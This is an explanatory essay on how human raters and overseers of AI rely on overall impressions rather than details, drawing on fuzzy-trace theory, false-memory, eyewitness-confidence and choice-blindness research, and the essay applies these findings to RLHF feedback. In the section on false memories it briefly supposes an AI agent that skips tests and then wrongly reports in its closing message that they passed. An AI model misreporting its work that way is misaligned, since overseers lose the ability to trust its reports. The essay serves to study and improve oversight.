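# Gist-based judgment in human overseers of AI and its effect on feedback quality

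## What is a gist impression, and where does it enter feedback on AI?

Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems ask people, called raters, to score, compare or approve the systems' outputs, and then train later versions on those judgments. "Overseer" is a broader term that also includes anyone supervising an AI system in use. A rater can judge an output by looking for specific details, such as a wrong date or a command that deletes the wrong file, or by reading it through and going by the overall impression it leaves. Psychologists who study memory call that impression the gist, a mental representation of something's overall meaning without its exact details. Raters presumably do some of both. The proportions matter because a polished output can leave a good impression and still be wrong.

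Suppose a rater is comparing two answers to the question of when the Suez Canal opened. One is three tidy paragraphs long, includes some history about Ferdinand de Lesseps, and gives the year as 1859, which is when digging began. The other is two plain sentences and gives the correct year, 1869. The rater picks the longer answer and ticks "more accurate" as the reason.

It would have been fair for the rater to tick "better written". But "more accurate" is a claim about details, and the other answer is right on the only detail where the two disagree. This example is invented, but researchers have built pairs much like it. For *Style Over Substance* (2023), they had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write answers of about 100 or 50 words, some with made-up names or wrong numbers. When the model failed to include an intended error, they added it by hand. Crowd workers, experts and language models then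 compared the answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The canal rater made a pairwise comparison, as visitors do on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. Other raters see one output at a time and rate it on a short labelled scale (a Likert scale) or give it a number. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers all three formats and adds that the order of the outputs matters, because raters may favour a position on the screen.

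Approval is a different job, in which a person decides whether to let through work finished by an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The nearest experiment is probably *Bias in the Loop* (2025), in which annotators accepted or corrected entries that an AI system had already filled in for tables of emissions data. Annotators who liked AI more left more of its mistakes uncorrected. But the system's accuracy on the first three screens made no difference to how they treated the next seven, so they do not seem to have formed a lasting impression of this particular system. The result carries over only loosely to a long stretch of agent work, which has far more to check than tables whose right answers a person could check one at a time.

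Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to use ratings in training, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe it in three stages. Annotators compare pairs of responses, or sometimes rate single ones. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

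The reward model gives each answer a score, r. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95.

Suppose the reward model initially ranks the answers in the canal case correctly, scoring the short correct answer 1.5 and the long wrong one 0.5. It then gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(1)), or about 0.27, that a rater picks the long answer. When the rater does pick it, training raises the long answer's score and lowers the short one's to make that choice more probable. If raters choose the long answer in 73 of every 100 such pairs, its score settles about 1 above the short answer's. The formula uses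 only the rater's choice, not the date or the tick beside "more accurate".

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that the choices always express a preference. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Gist is a separate problem that consistency checks would probably miss. The paper describes a similar problem, in which an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable on a retest. A rater who always takes "accurate" to mean "sounds like an expert" will look just as reliable.

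### Two kinds of memory

The most developed account of gist is fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd proposed to explain findings about memory and reasoning together. Its basic distinction is between gist traces and verbatim traces. A verbatim trace is a memory of exact wording or other surface details. *The impact of implicit scalar alternatives on the products of language comprehension* gives the example of someone who reads "The man was bitten by the dog" and may remember that a dog bit a man but forget that the sentence was passive.

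In the theory Reyna (2012) describes in *A new intuitionism*, people encode the meaning of material (a gist trace) and its exact wording (a verbatim trace) in parallel and store them separately, so either can exist without the other. Reyna calls it a popular misconception that people extract the meaning from the words and then discard the words. If an experimenter flashes the word "doctor" too briefly for anyone to identify it, people still respond faster to "nurse" afterwards, so they have picked up meaning without the word. Nonsense syllables leave only a verbatim trace because they have no meaning, and memory for them fades quickly.

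Experiments with sentences test the separation more directly. Soon after reading, whether people remembered a given sentence exactly told the experimenters nothing about whether the same people would also "recognise" a paraphrase they had never seen. If the gist came out of the verbatim trace, the two ought to have gone together. A week later they did go together, and Reyna's explanation is that by then people were using gist to answer both questions. Verbatim traces fade sooner. A witness to a bank robbery, in the example from *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, loses the red of the robber's jacket before losing the robbery. (These experiments belong to a large literature on false memory.)

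Different cues also bring back different traces. Showing people the original words favours the verbatim trace, while a new sentence with the same meaning favours the gist. It also matters what people are asked to judge. Suppose they have read that the bird is in the cage and that the cage is under the table. "The bird is under the table" is then true, but it wasn't one of the sentences. People asked whether they read it need to remember the wording to answer correctly, and they often get it wrong. Something similar may hold for raters. "Which answer is better?" is a different cue from "Is the year right?", and a rater could answer the first honestly without ever thinking of the year.

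Reyna's position is that people use their memories to represent information even when they can see it, so the canal rater may rely on memory even with both answers on the screen. The argument here depends heavily on that remark, which Reyna makes only in a parenthesis. Looking up at a date takes a second, and some raters will do it. Whether most do is an open question, and no study seems to have measured gist and verbatim memory in people who rate AI outputs. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) applied the theory to an AI assistant that summarised people's own notes, in either gist or verbatim form, as they gathered evidence for a choice. In two experiments with 54 participants each, people decided more accurately and felt more confident with the assistant than without it, especially when the evidence came in an unpredictable pattern.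 Verbatim summaries led people to explore more, and gist summaries helped them combine what they had more efficiently. However, participants used the assistant's output to choose between two options and were not asked to rate it.

### How coarse a judgment can be

Gist can be more or less precise. *Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers* gives the example of a farmer with 5 sheep, 11 cows and 3 dogs. Those counts are the exact level, which is strictly speaking verbatim rather than gist. "More cows than dogs" is ordinal gist. At the coarser categorical level, the farmer has some cows rather than none. According to Reyna, most adults begin at the categorical level and move to a more precise one only if the task forces them to. The theory calls this tendency the fuzzy-processing preference.

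*When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (Reyna, 2018) illustrates this with a puzzle about gambles that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Option A is $1 million for certain. Option B is an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. B is worth $390,000 more on average, but many people choose A. At the categorical level, the choice is between some money and a gamble on some money or none, and that difference is enough for people to choose A. In a second pair of options, C is an 11% chance of $1 million and D is a 10% chance of $5 million, and each otherwise pays nothing. Both are "some money or none" at the categorical level, so people have to move to the next level and compare less money with more money. Many who chose A now choose D. The two preferences are inconsistent under the standard theory of rational choice, but according to fuzzy-trace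 theory, people used the coarsest distinction that separated the options each time.

A more pointed test uses a problem in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain option, but most choose the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. Reyna reports that the difference between the two wordings nearly disappears when the experimenter hides the "no one" part of the gamble, and grows when only that part is shown. This pattern fits the idea that people contrast some with none better than the idea that they weigh quantities. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* points out a weakness in the evidence, which is that several of the tests comparing fuzzy-trace theory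 with its main rival describe the gamble incompletely. Reyna replies that the instructions had already supplied the missing part.

These levels correspond to the ways people rate AI. Approving or rejecting an agent's work requires only a categorical judgment of whether it is acceptable. Choosing between two answers requires ranking them, though if one is clearly bad, a categorical judgment is enough. Scoring an answer from 0 to 100 requires estimating a quantity. If adults use the least precise representation that the task allows, approvals should rest on the coarsest judgments and hundred-point scores on the finest.

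This match is an inference from the theory, and its support is indirect. In *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, Reyna, Edelson and colleagues (2025) asked 722 students and 185 other adults to rate the overall risk of a flu vaccine as none, low, medium or high. Participants also rated eleven specific risks, such as a bad reaction, from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers expected the crude question to draw more on gist and the percentages more on verbatim memory, though they granted that no measure draws on only one. Brust-Renck and colleagues (2014), in *A Fuzzy-Trace Theory Account of Contradictory Relations Between Risk Perception and Risk-Taking*, used the same approach with 826 participants, varying how specific the question was and how people could respond.

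The percentage questions, however, used a finer scale than the crude question and were also about specific things. A typical hundred-point rating of an AI answer has only the fine scale. The rater is still asked how good the answer is overall, and can get to 80 by thinking "pretty good" and then picking a number to match. If raters do this, the finer scale adds no detail, and asking about specific things probably matters more than using a fine scale.

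### Haste, halo and timing

A slow, conscientious rater may still judge by gist. Reyna treats intuition and impulsivity as separate processes. From childhood to adulthood, people rely more on gist and become less impulsive. A heavy mental load does not impair gist-based reasoning, and Reyna argues that gist serves people well in many real decisions. In the flu study, people's overall sense of risk and benefit predicted whether they got vaccinated, while their scores on a short test of reflective thinking did not. A minimum reading time would therefore not by itself make anyone go back and check 1859.

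A person's overall verdict can also differ from their verdicts on the parts. In the surveys behind *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judged annotations of ableist language sentence by sentence, and agreed with a human's annotations about as often as with an AI system's. When asked which annotator they preferred, 43.9% chose the AI, 23.4% chose the human, and the rest had no preference. The paper suggests that the AI's annotations looked more coherent or better formatted when people considered them all together. The preference could therefore reflect a gist impression. But participants also favoured the AI's corrections in six of the seven surveys and slightly favoured the human's identifications in six, so they may have preferred the AI overall just because they cared more about corrections.

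The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression on ratings of separate qualities. In the canal case, the gist is the impression of a competent answer, and the halo effect is that impression's influence on which answer the rater marks "more accurate". A rater who answers only one overall question can judge by gist without a halo effect, because there is no separate quality to rate.

Halo is hard to prove because good qualities really do occur together. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), which covers 776 conversations with seven AI models, people's ratings of response quality and task completion correlated at 0.79. The paper takes this to mean that models which respond well also tend to complete the task, but a strong halo would produce the same correlation. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which looks at essay marking, trained human raters' scores for different traits of an essay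 correlated at 0.54 to 0.74, mostly because good writers are good at several things. After a statistical correction for this, one group of raters had almost no halo left (0.00 to 0.07) and another still had 0.26. When the researchers applied the correction to the human raters and AI judges together, the figures for the same humans rose to between 0.36 and 0.59. Because the result depends on which raters are analysed together, halo figures from different studies are almost impossible to compare.

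A better test is to change one quality and see whether ratings of the others change. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators checked AI outputs for ten types of error. Some outputs were answers the same model had written to a different question, which made them irrelevant but no more repetitive. The annotators marked these answers down for relevance but not for repetition. The paper still raises the possibility of a halo effect, in which annotators who have decided a response is bad think it more likely to contain errors. Factual errors also lowered overall scores much less than refusals to answer did.

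Raters may also fail to keep the criteria apart. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged four chatbots over three rounds. They often confused correctness with relevance, consistency or the quality of the sources, and relied more on fluency and form as the tasks got denser. All three evaluators were from the research team, so the study illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate how common it is.

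Judgments also differ in when they form. In 1986 the psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park distinguished on-line judgments, which people form while information is coming in, from memory-based judgments, which they form later from what they can recall. Someone judging on-line may forget a detail after it has changed their judgment, so the details they recall afterwards need not match the judgment. In developmental research, *Explaining “Memory Free” Reasoning* similarly reports that children's inferences often did not depend on their memory for the facts they had reasoned from.

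This makes gist-based judgment harder to detect. A rater might notice "1859", mark the answer down for it, and a few minutes later be unable to say what was wrong. Failure to recall a detail is therefore weak evidence that a rating came from gist, since the rater may have used the detail and then forgotten it. The problem probably varies with the task. Raters can judge two short answers as they read them, but a person approving several hours of an agent's work relies more on memory, because the early steps are no longer on the screen.

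### Confidence and calibration

Ratings often come with a degree of confidence, explicit or not. Calibration is the match between how confident a rater is and how often the rater is right. Imagine that the canal rater compares 200 pairs for which experts have already settled the correct choice, and states a confidence each time. The figures are invented:

| Stated confidence | Comparisons | Correct | Accuracy |
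|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 95% | 50 | 36 | 72% |

When this rater reports 60% confidence, about 60% of their judgments are correct. Their judgments at 95% confidence are barely more accurate than those at 80%. Their confidence averages about 79% and their accuracy 68.5%, so they are overconfident by about ten percentage points.

Accuracy and calibration don't always go together. A rater who reports 55% confidence every time and is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. Still, a developer can rely on confidence to choose which ratings to recheck only if raters are well calibrated. In the table, 14 of the 50 choices made at 95% confidence are wrong, and a developer who rechecks only low-confidence choices will never find them.

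## What does eyewitness research show about confidence without detail?

Much of what psychologists know about confident mistakes comes from studying eyewitnesses. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, report that DNA testing had overturned 349 wrongful convictions since 1989, and that mistaken eyewitness identification contributed to more than 70% of them. Most of these witnesses were honest, so researchers have studied how someone can sincerely remember something that did not happen, and whether the person's confidence helps reveal the error.

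### False memories from gist

A simple experiment produces false memories within minutes. People study a list of words related to sleep, such as "bed", "pillow", "blanket" and "tired", but not "sleep" itself. James Deese devised the method in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in 1995. In one of their experiments, students heard 16 lists of 15 words and tried to recall half of the lists right after hearing each one. Later they took a test in which they marked words as old or new. For the lists they had tried to recall, they marked the missing theme words as old 81% of the time and said they remembered hearing them 58% of the time. For the other lists, the figures were 72% and 38%.

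According to fuzzy-trace theory, people falsely recognize "sleep" because it fits the gist of the list at least as well as the words that were on it. A rival theory is that each word on the list activates "sleep" in people's mental network of associations, so it seems familiar by the time of the test. Coburn, Dogra and colleagues (2021), in *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, reviewed 40 articles and found results that fit both theories. They also report that false recognition ranged from 11% to 84% across 55 lists, so 81% is near the top of the range.

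Stories can have the same effect. In 1974 the psychologists Sulin and Dooling gave people a short passage about an unruly girl, who was named Carol Harris in half the copies and Helen Keller in the other half. A week later the experimenters asked whether the passage had included the sentence "She was deaf, dumb, and blind". It had not, but about 50% of the Helen Keller readers said it had, compared with 5% of the others. The passages were otherwise identical, so the difference came from what people already knew about Keller.

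Someone reviewing an AI agent's work could make the same mistake. Coding agents usually run a project's tests before they finish. A reviewer who knows this might remember reading that the agent ran them when it had skipped them. Source monitoring means working out whether a memory came from observation or from expectation, and some researchers have trained raters to do it.

Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, objects to calling the word-list errors false memories, because a person who accepts "sleep" accurately remembers what the list was about and lacks only the exact words. Schooler reserves the term for cases in which someone picks up wrong information after the event, and argues that fuzzy-trace theory explains these poorly. If a witness saw a gun and later reads about a knife, the gist is "weapon" both times, so the distinction between gist and verbatim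 memory does little to explain why the witness later remembers a knife.

The objection matters for oversight because the two errors have different remedies. A reviewer who infers from a smooth-looking log that the tests passed is relying on gist and needs to look for the test results. If the agent wrongly reports in its closing message that the tests passed, a reviewer who believes it has picked up misinformation, and reading the log before the message might help.

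### Separating gist from verbatim memory

When someone accepts "sleep" on an ordinary test, the experimenter can't tell whether the person had a vivid illusion of hearing it, had a vague sense that it fitted, or guessed. Conjoint recognition separates these possibilities by giving the same kind of test under three different instructions. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* (Liu and Brainerd, 2026) describes the method in detail. Suppose participants study "pine", "oak" and "willow". The test contains words they studied, new words with a similar meaning such as "maple", and unrelated new words. One group has to accept only the studied words (verbatim instructions, V), another only the similar new words (gist instructions, G), and a third both (VG).

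The model then assumes that "maple" has one of four effects:

| Effect of "maple" | Probability | V | G | VG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection rejection: the person recalls the words actually studied | R | reject | accept | accept |
| Phantom recollection: the person vividly "remembers" studying "maple" | (1 − R)P | accept | reject | accept |
| Gist similarity: the meaning seems familiar | (1 − R)(1 − P)S | accept | accept | accept |
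| None of these, so the person guesses | (1 − R)(1 − P)(1 − S) | accept at rate b | accept at rate b | accept at rate b |

Only the first effect uses a verbatim trace. Phantom recollection and gist similarity both come from gist, which is stronger in the first of them. Adding up the acceptances in a column gives the acceptance rate for that instruction. Under V, for instance, it is:

p(V) = (1 − R)P + (1 − R)(1 − P)S + (1 − R)(1 − P)(1 − S)b

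Researchers can calculate the parameters from acceptance rates. Suppose, in an invented example, that people accept similar new words 62% of the time under V, 42% under G and 82% under VG, and accept unrelated words 10% of the time under all three. Unrelated words match neither kind of trace, so b is 0.10. The VG and V columns differ only in the first row, so R is 0.82 − 0.62, or 0.20. The VG and G columns differ only in the second row, so (1 − R)P is 0.40 and P is 0.50. Putting these values into the equation for V gives an S of 0.50.

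Real data are messier, partly because people guess at different rates under different instructions. The full model therefore adds three guessing parameters and three more memory parameters for the words people did study. That makes nine unknowns for nine observed acceptance rates, so the model would fit perfectly. To make the fit testable, researchers usually assume that people guess equally often under G and VG.

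*Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* reports that, for lists like the sleep list, the method put phantom recollection at 75% and vague gist at 24%. Phantom recollection was still larger a week later. Gist can therefore produce memories that seem detailed. A reviewer who is asked "Do you definitely remember seeing that?" may honestly but mistakenly say yes, whereas asking where it is in the log would settle the matter.

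In a simpler version of the test, each person sorts the words into old, similar and unrelated. Liu and Brainerd refitted the data from 176 experimental conditions in 26 articles that had used this version. They conclude that it validly separates gist from verbatim memory, but that its format makes recollection rejection unusually difficult. It would suit studies of AI oversight, where people could review an agent's log and then sort statements into those the log contained, those that would have fitted but weren't in it, and those unrelated to it.

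### What happens as time passes

If false memories are based on gist, they should outlast true ones. Coburn and colleagues found that they mostly do when people have to recall the words themselves. In one of the studies they reviewed, people recalled five word lists immediately, after one week or after three weeks. Recall of the words on the lists fell with delay, while false recall of the theme words stayed about the same. Confidence also fell for the true memories and held steady for the false ones.

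The finding has limits. In another experiment, true and false recall both declined over a week, but true recall declined faster at first. In a third, false recall fell between two weeks and two months while true recall did not, although false memories were more common at both points. Results for recognition are mixed. Over 48 hours, recognition of real words fell in one study while false recognition held steady, but in another study the two fell at similar rates.

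The shortest delays may be the most relevant to overseers. In an experiment with 24 lists, people who recalled each list immediately produced words from the list at a higher rate than theme words that weren't on it. After 30 seconds, the two rates were equal. Some experiments find false memories after only three or four seconds. A person who spends an hour reading an agent's log could therefore confuse its gist with its contents well before the end, though a log is far more varied than a list of related words.

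Warnings may not help much. Coburn and colleagues found only one study that warned people between two tests. Participants told not to call related words "old" accepted fewer theme words, but also fewer of the words they had studied. They required more evidence before saying "old" (a stricter response criterion), but were no better at telling the words apart. Another group learned about the illusion and how to avoid it, but this changed neither rate. A reminder to "watch out for errors" might likewise lead raters to reject more outputs, including good ones.

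### When confidence is informative

*Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition* reports two studies in which people's sense of remembering affected their confidence more than it affected their accuracy. In the first study, confidence and accuracy had no overall relationship when people lacked that sense.

Yet Wixted and Wells found that adults who identify a suspect in a lineup with high confidence are usually right if the police follow what they call "pristine" procedures. The lineup must contain one suspect among several people known to be innocent, and nobody should stand out. The officer running it must not influence the witness, and the witness has to state a confidence level immediately, on the first test of memory. Low confidence is a sign that the identification may be wrong, whether or not the conditions are pristine.

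Wixted and Wells's main example is Jennifer Thompson, who confidently identified Ronald Cotton in court in 1985 as the man who had raped her. DNA evidence cleared Cotton after more than ten years in prison. When Thompson first looked at the photographs, she hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." Her confidence grew after police confirmed her choice. Wixted and Wells blame the legal system for ignoring her first answer.

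This reading of the evidence has critics. The American Psychological Association has cited estimates that the correlation between confidence and accuracy is roughly 0 to 0.29. Wixted and Wells reply that such pessimism is justified only when the identification procedure is flawed or when witnesses state their confidence after the initial identification. Other memory researchers doubt that high confidence should outweigh everything else known about an identification, but agree that low initial confidence may be a warning sign.

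Most researchers also accept that confidence has limits as a guide to accuracy. In *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure*, Sauerland, Tupper and colleagues (2023) showed 293 people a film of a wallet theft and then a lineup of eight. Confidence strongly predicted accuracy for those who picked someone, but only weakly for those who said the thief was absent. *Postdictive confidence (but not predictive confidence) predicts eyewitness memory accuracy* found that confidence stated after the identification predicted accuracy, while a prediction made beforehand did not.

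Confidence predicts accuracy in a lineup but not for "sleep," probably because the wrong answers differ in how well they match memory. "Sleep" matches the gist of its list almost perfectly. The innocent people in a fair lineup resemble the suspect, but none of them should match the witness's memory especially well. Even highly confident identifications become much less reliable when a lineup is unfair, which fits this explanation. An incorrect AI answer that reads like an expert's is closer to "sleep" than to an innocent person in a fair lineup. If so, raters' confidence will predict their accuracy less well than the best lineup results suggest.

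### What feedback does to confidence

In a 1998 experiment, Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield tested what had happened to Thompson. They showed people a security video of a man, followed by photographs that did not include him, so everyone who picked a photograph was wrong. The experimenter told some of them that they had identified the suspect. Those people later reported having been more certain when they chose, and even having had a better view of the man, than people who were told nothing. A meta-analysis by Wells and colleagues in 2014 confirmed that such feedback inflates witnesses' confidence. Other work found that the feedback also makes it harder for people evaluating the testimony to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

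Raters often receive feedback too, for example when a developer tells them they agreed with the majority or an expert. If this feedback affects them as it affects witnesses, a rater who guessed correctly may later remember having been sure. Calibration figures based on that later report would be wrong, even though the rater's original judgment had not changed.

### Features, familiarity and speed

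In a study of 183 real criminal cases, about 30% of witnesses explained their choice by citing a physical feature of the perpetrator. Others say only that the person looks familiar, which is about as close as a witness comes to reporting a gist impression.

Dobolyi, in *The Role of Feature and Familiarity Justifications*, found that people who chose a face because it looked familiar were less accurate than people who gave other reasons, and that their high confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy. Sauerland and colleagues describe another experiment in which confidence predicted accuracy well for every type of justification except familiarity. These findings support asking people for reasons, but they don't show that giving reasons made anyone more accurate, because a witness who remembers a detail such as the thief's eyes probably had a better memory to begin with.

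Describing something can damage memory for it. In verbal overshadowing, which Schooler discusses, people who put a nonverbal memory into words then rely on a vaguer version of it. The risk is presumably greater for someone rating AI-generated images or voices than for someone rating text, which is already in words.

Observers may draw the wrong conclusion from a witness's reasons. In *Judging guilt and accuracy*, Dodson and Dobolyi (2017) showed 300 people lineups with a witness's choice marked and asked how likely the chosen person was to be guilty, on a scale from 50% to 100%. When a highly confident witness cited a visible feature ("I remember his chin"), the average answer was 68.67%. It was 78.85% when the witness gave no reason and 81.50% when the reason was one no observer could check, such as "He is very familiar". People seem to look at the feature, find it ordinary, and trust the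 witness less.

A developer who audits raters' explanations could make the same mistake. An auditor can question a specific claim like "the year is wrong" more easily than a vague one like "this one just seems more reliable." But unlike a juror, the auditor can look up the year, and a wrong year is an error no matter how ordinary it looks.

Decision speed also helps predict accuracy, at least for faces. Dodson (2020), in *Distinguishing Between Reliable and Unreliable Eyewitnesses*, describes an experiment in which the most confident identifications were nearly 95% accurate when people made them within a few seconds, nearly 75% accurate at around 10 seconds, and close to 50% accurate when they took even longer. This probably does not carry over to raters. People recognise a familiar face quickly, but checking whether a paragraph is accurate takes time, so a quick rating may mean that the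 rater skipped the check.

Dodson found that among people who were 100% confident, those slightly above average at recognising faces were right about 90% of the time, and those slightly below average nearly 60%. Among the weakest, people with full confidence were little more accurate than people with none. If raters differ in the same way, a developer should measure each rater's calibration on outputs whose quality experts have already established before deciding whose confidence to trust.

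### Does recording details early help?

Police often cannot interview a witness for days or weeks. The Self-Administered Interview is a booklet that witnesses can fill in at the scene. It guides them to picture the event again, write down everything they remember without guessing, describe the people involved and sketch the scene. When its designers tested it in 2009, people who completed it recalled more correct details a week later than people who had given no early account.

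Later results are less encouraging. Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson, in *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect*, had 114 students watch a three-minute video of a burglary. Some then completed the interview, some wrote down freely what they remembered, and some did neither. Those who completed the interview initially reported more than those who wrote freely, especially about people. On a multiple-choice test one to two weeks later, they gave fewer wrong answers than students who had done neither, but no more correct ones. In a second experiment with 141 people, neither kind of early recall protected participants from a misleading written account. The first experiment had too few participants to reliably detect anything but large effects, so it may have missed a modest benefit.

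*Do witnesses of functional/dissociative seizures recall them accurately?* tested early structured questions in a medical setting and also found no evidence that they improved later recall. Witnesses correctly reported about two thirds of a seizure's features immediately afterwards, 59% after two weeks and 53% after seven weeks. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Reviewing an agent's work is arguably closer to this task than to a lineup, because the reviewer has to report many details of an event rather than pick out one face.

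### Applying this to people who rate AI

These findings probably apply more to someone reviewing a long conversation or an agent's log than to someone comparing two short answers that stay on the screen. But unlike a witness, the reviewer of a log can go back and look, so early notes might be more useful to a reviewer than they were to Bird and colleagues' students. A note such as "deleted a file at step 40, check why" helps the reviewer find the right step even if it doesn't improve their memory. A summary of the log would save time, but could also give the reviewer a misleading gist.

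The witness research suggests a few other procedures, though these experiments didn't test them on AI raters. Developers could ask raters how confident they are immediately after each judgment, before they learn what anyone else decided, and keep that first rating even if they later revise it. Developers could also ask what each judgment is based on, and recheck confident ratings based only on the answer seeming right. In *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses*, Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson (2022) found that witnesses' own descriptions of their confidence helped predict accuracy beyond their numerical ratings, so it may be worth asking raters to describe their confidence in a sentence as well as give a number.

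Developers should be more careful with confident approvals than with confident error reports. A rater who approves an output judges that it has no serious errors, much like a witness who says that the thief is not in the lineup. Confidence predicted accuracy only weakly for that kind of decision. A rater who reports an error is more like a witness who picks someone from the lineup, and can point to the error. The parallel is loose, but it suggests rechecking a random sample of approvals regardless of how confident the raters were.

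## Do people who rate AI outputs rely on evidence or on an overall impression?

Asking raters may not settle this, because people are often wrong about why they preferred something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that nobody mentioned position as a reason. They described differences between the stockings instead.

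Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain a judgment with a theory of what ought to have influenced it, and that the explanation is correct whenever the theory is (summarised in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). A rater who ticks "more accurate" may have relied on accuracy, or may just assume that a sensible rater would. The tick looks the same either way, so researchers need other evidence to tell which happened.

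### Swapped choices

One way to test whether raters rely on evidence is to swap their choice for the option they rejected and see whether they notice. Petter Johansson and colleagues demonstrated the failure to notice, called choice blindness, in 2005 by asking people which of two faces they preferred and then secretly switching the faces. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

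Wu adapted this experiment to AI feedback. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed a single response and asked the worker to justify choosing it. On four of those pages, the response was the one the worker had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and all 18 objections came from 11 people. When people missed a swap, their justifications were about as long as their ordinary ones and took about as long to write. Wu then had language models sort the justifications by which response they described, and checked the results by hand:

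| Type | Share of swaps | What the person described | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 9% | The swap itself | An objection that this was not the selected answer |
| Recalled | 34.5% | The response they had chosen | Praise for details about Columbus's aims that only the chosen response contained |
| Accepted | 21% | The response on the page | Praise for a list of steps that only the swapped-in response contained |
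| Generic | 35.5% | Nothing specific to either | "Good response. I like it" |

In one "accepted" case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose a response explaining that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning and that people had come to associate it with the Devil. The page then displayed the other response, which describes Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. It does not explain the name. The participant praised this response for being "specific and accurate" and gave the remark about brightness as the example.

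The detail cited in that justification can't be the reason for the original choice, because the response the participant chose doesn't contain it. The participant presumably found it on the page while looking for something to write. A developer would probably still be pleased with the justification, because it names a particular detail that is more or less true of Venus. But a cited detail shows only that the rater could find support for a rating, not that the rating depended on it.

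The "recalled" justifications are odder because participants described the response they had chosen while a different one was in front of them. They clearly remembered something about their choice, though they would need only the gist to say that it "went into further details" about Columbus. They may also have barely looked at the page, which would have left them little chance of noticing the swap.

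Some participants seem to have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Detection was counted only when someone explicitly said the response was not theirs, so a person who called it poor but didn't object counted as having missed the swap. Nine people who never objected to a swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. A crowdworker who needs good approval ratings might well assume that the mistake was their own. Wu considers silent detection irrelevant because an annotation platform records only what raters report. That is fair for the platform, but silent detection means that 91% is an overestimate of how often people were fooled.

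The experiment also tests whether people remember a choice, not whether they chose well. The rater in the canal example could look up the date, use it to pick the right answer, and then miss a swap because the page has nothing to compare the new answer with. A rater who chose purely by length might notice the same swap at once, because three paragraphs have become two sentences. Annotation platforms do not normally swap people's answers, and many keep both responses on the screen.

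Many of the original preferences were probably weak, too. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their annotators only about 63% of the time. Forgetting which of two equally mediocre answers one picked is a minor error. Asking people how strongly they preferred a response before swapping it would show how much of the effect comes from near-ties.

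Fuzzy-trace theory predicts more specifically that people should notice a swap when the two responses differ in gist and miss it when they differ only in details. Wu chose pairs whose wording differed by at least a minimum amount, so some of them may have meant nearly the same thing. Sorting the 200 swaps by similarity of meaning would be an easy way to test the prediction.

### Stated priorities and actual ratings

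Chen and colleagues looked at whether people reward the qualities they say they value. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people from 35 countries talked to 21 language models. Participants first used sliders to rate how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them. Up to four models then answered each participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100, producing 29,347 ratings in total. The researchers compared only answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons weren't affected by some people asking harder questions or giving higher marks.

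They also computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were stand-ins for qualities in the survey. To approximate factuality, for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words per hundred words. The other five, which the survey had not asked about, were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers.

Length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for the other features and for which model wrote it. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.69 more points, lists and headings with 1.93 more, and refusal language with 2.14 fewer. Cautious phrases, the stand-in for safety, made almost no difference (0.05), although participants had rated the importance of safety at about 80 out of 100 on average.

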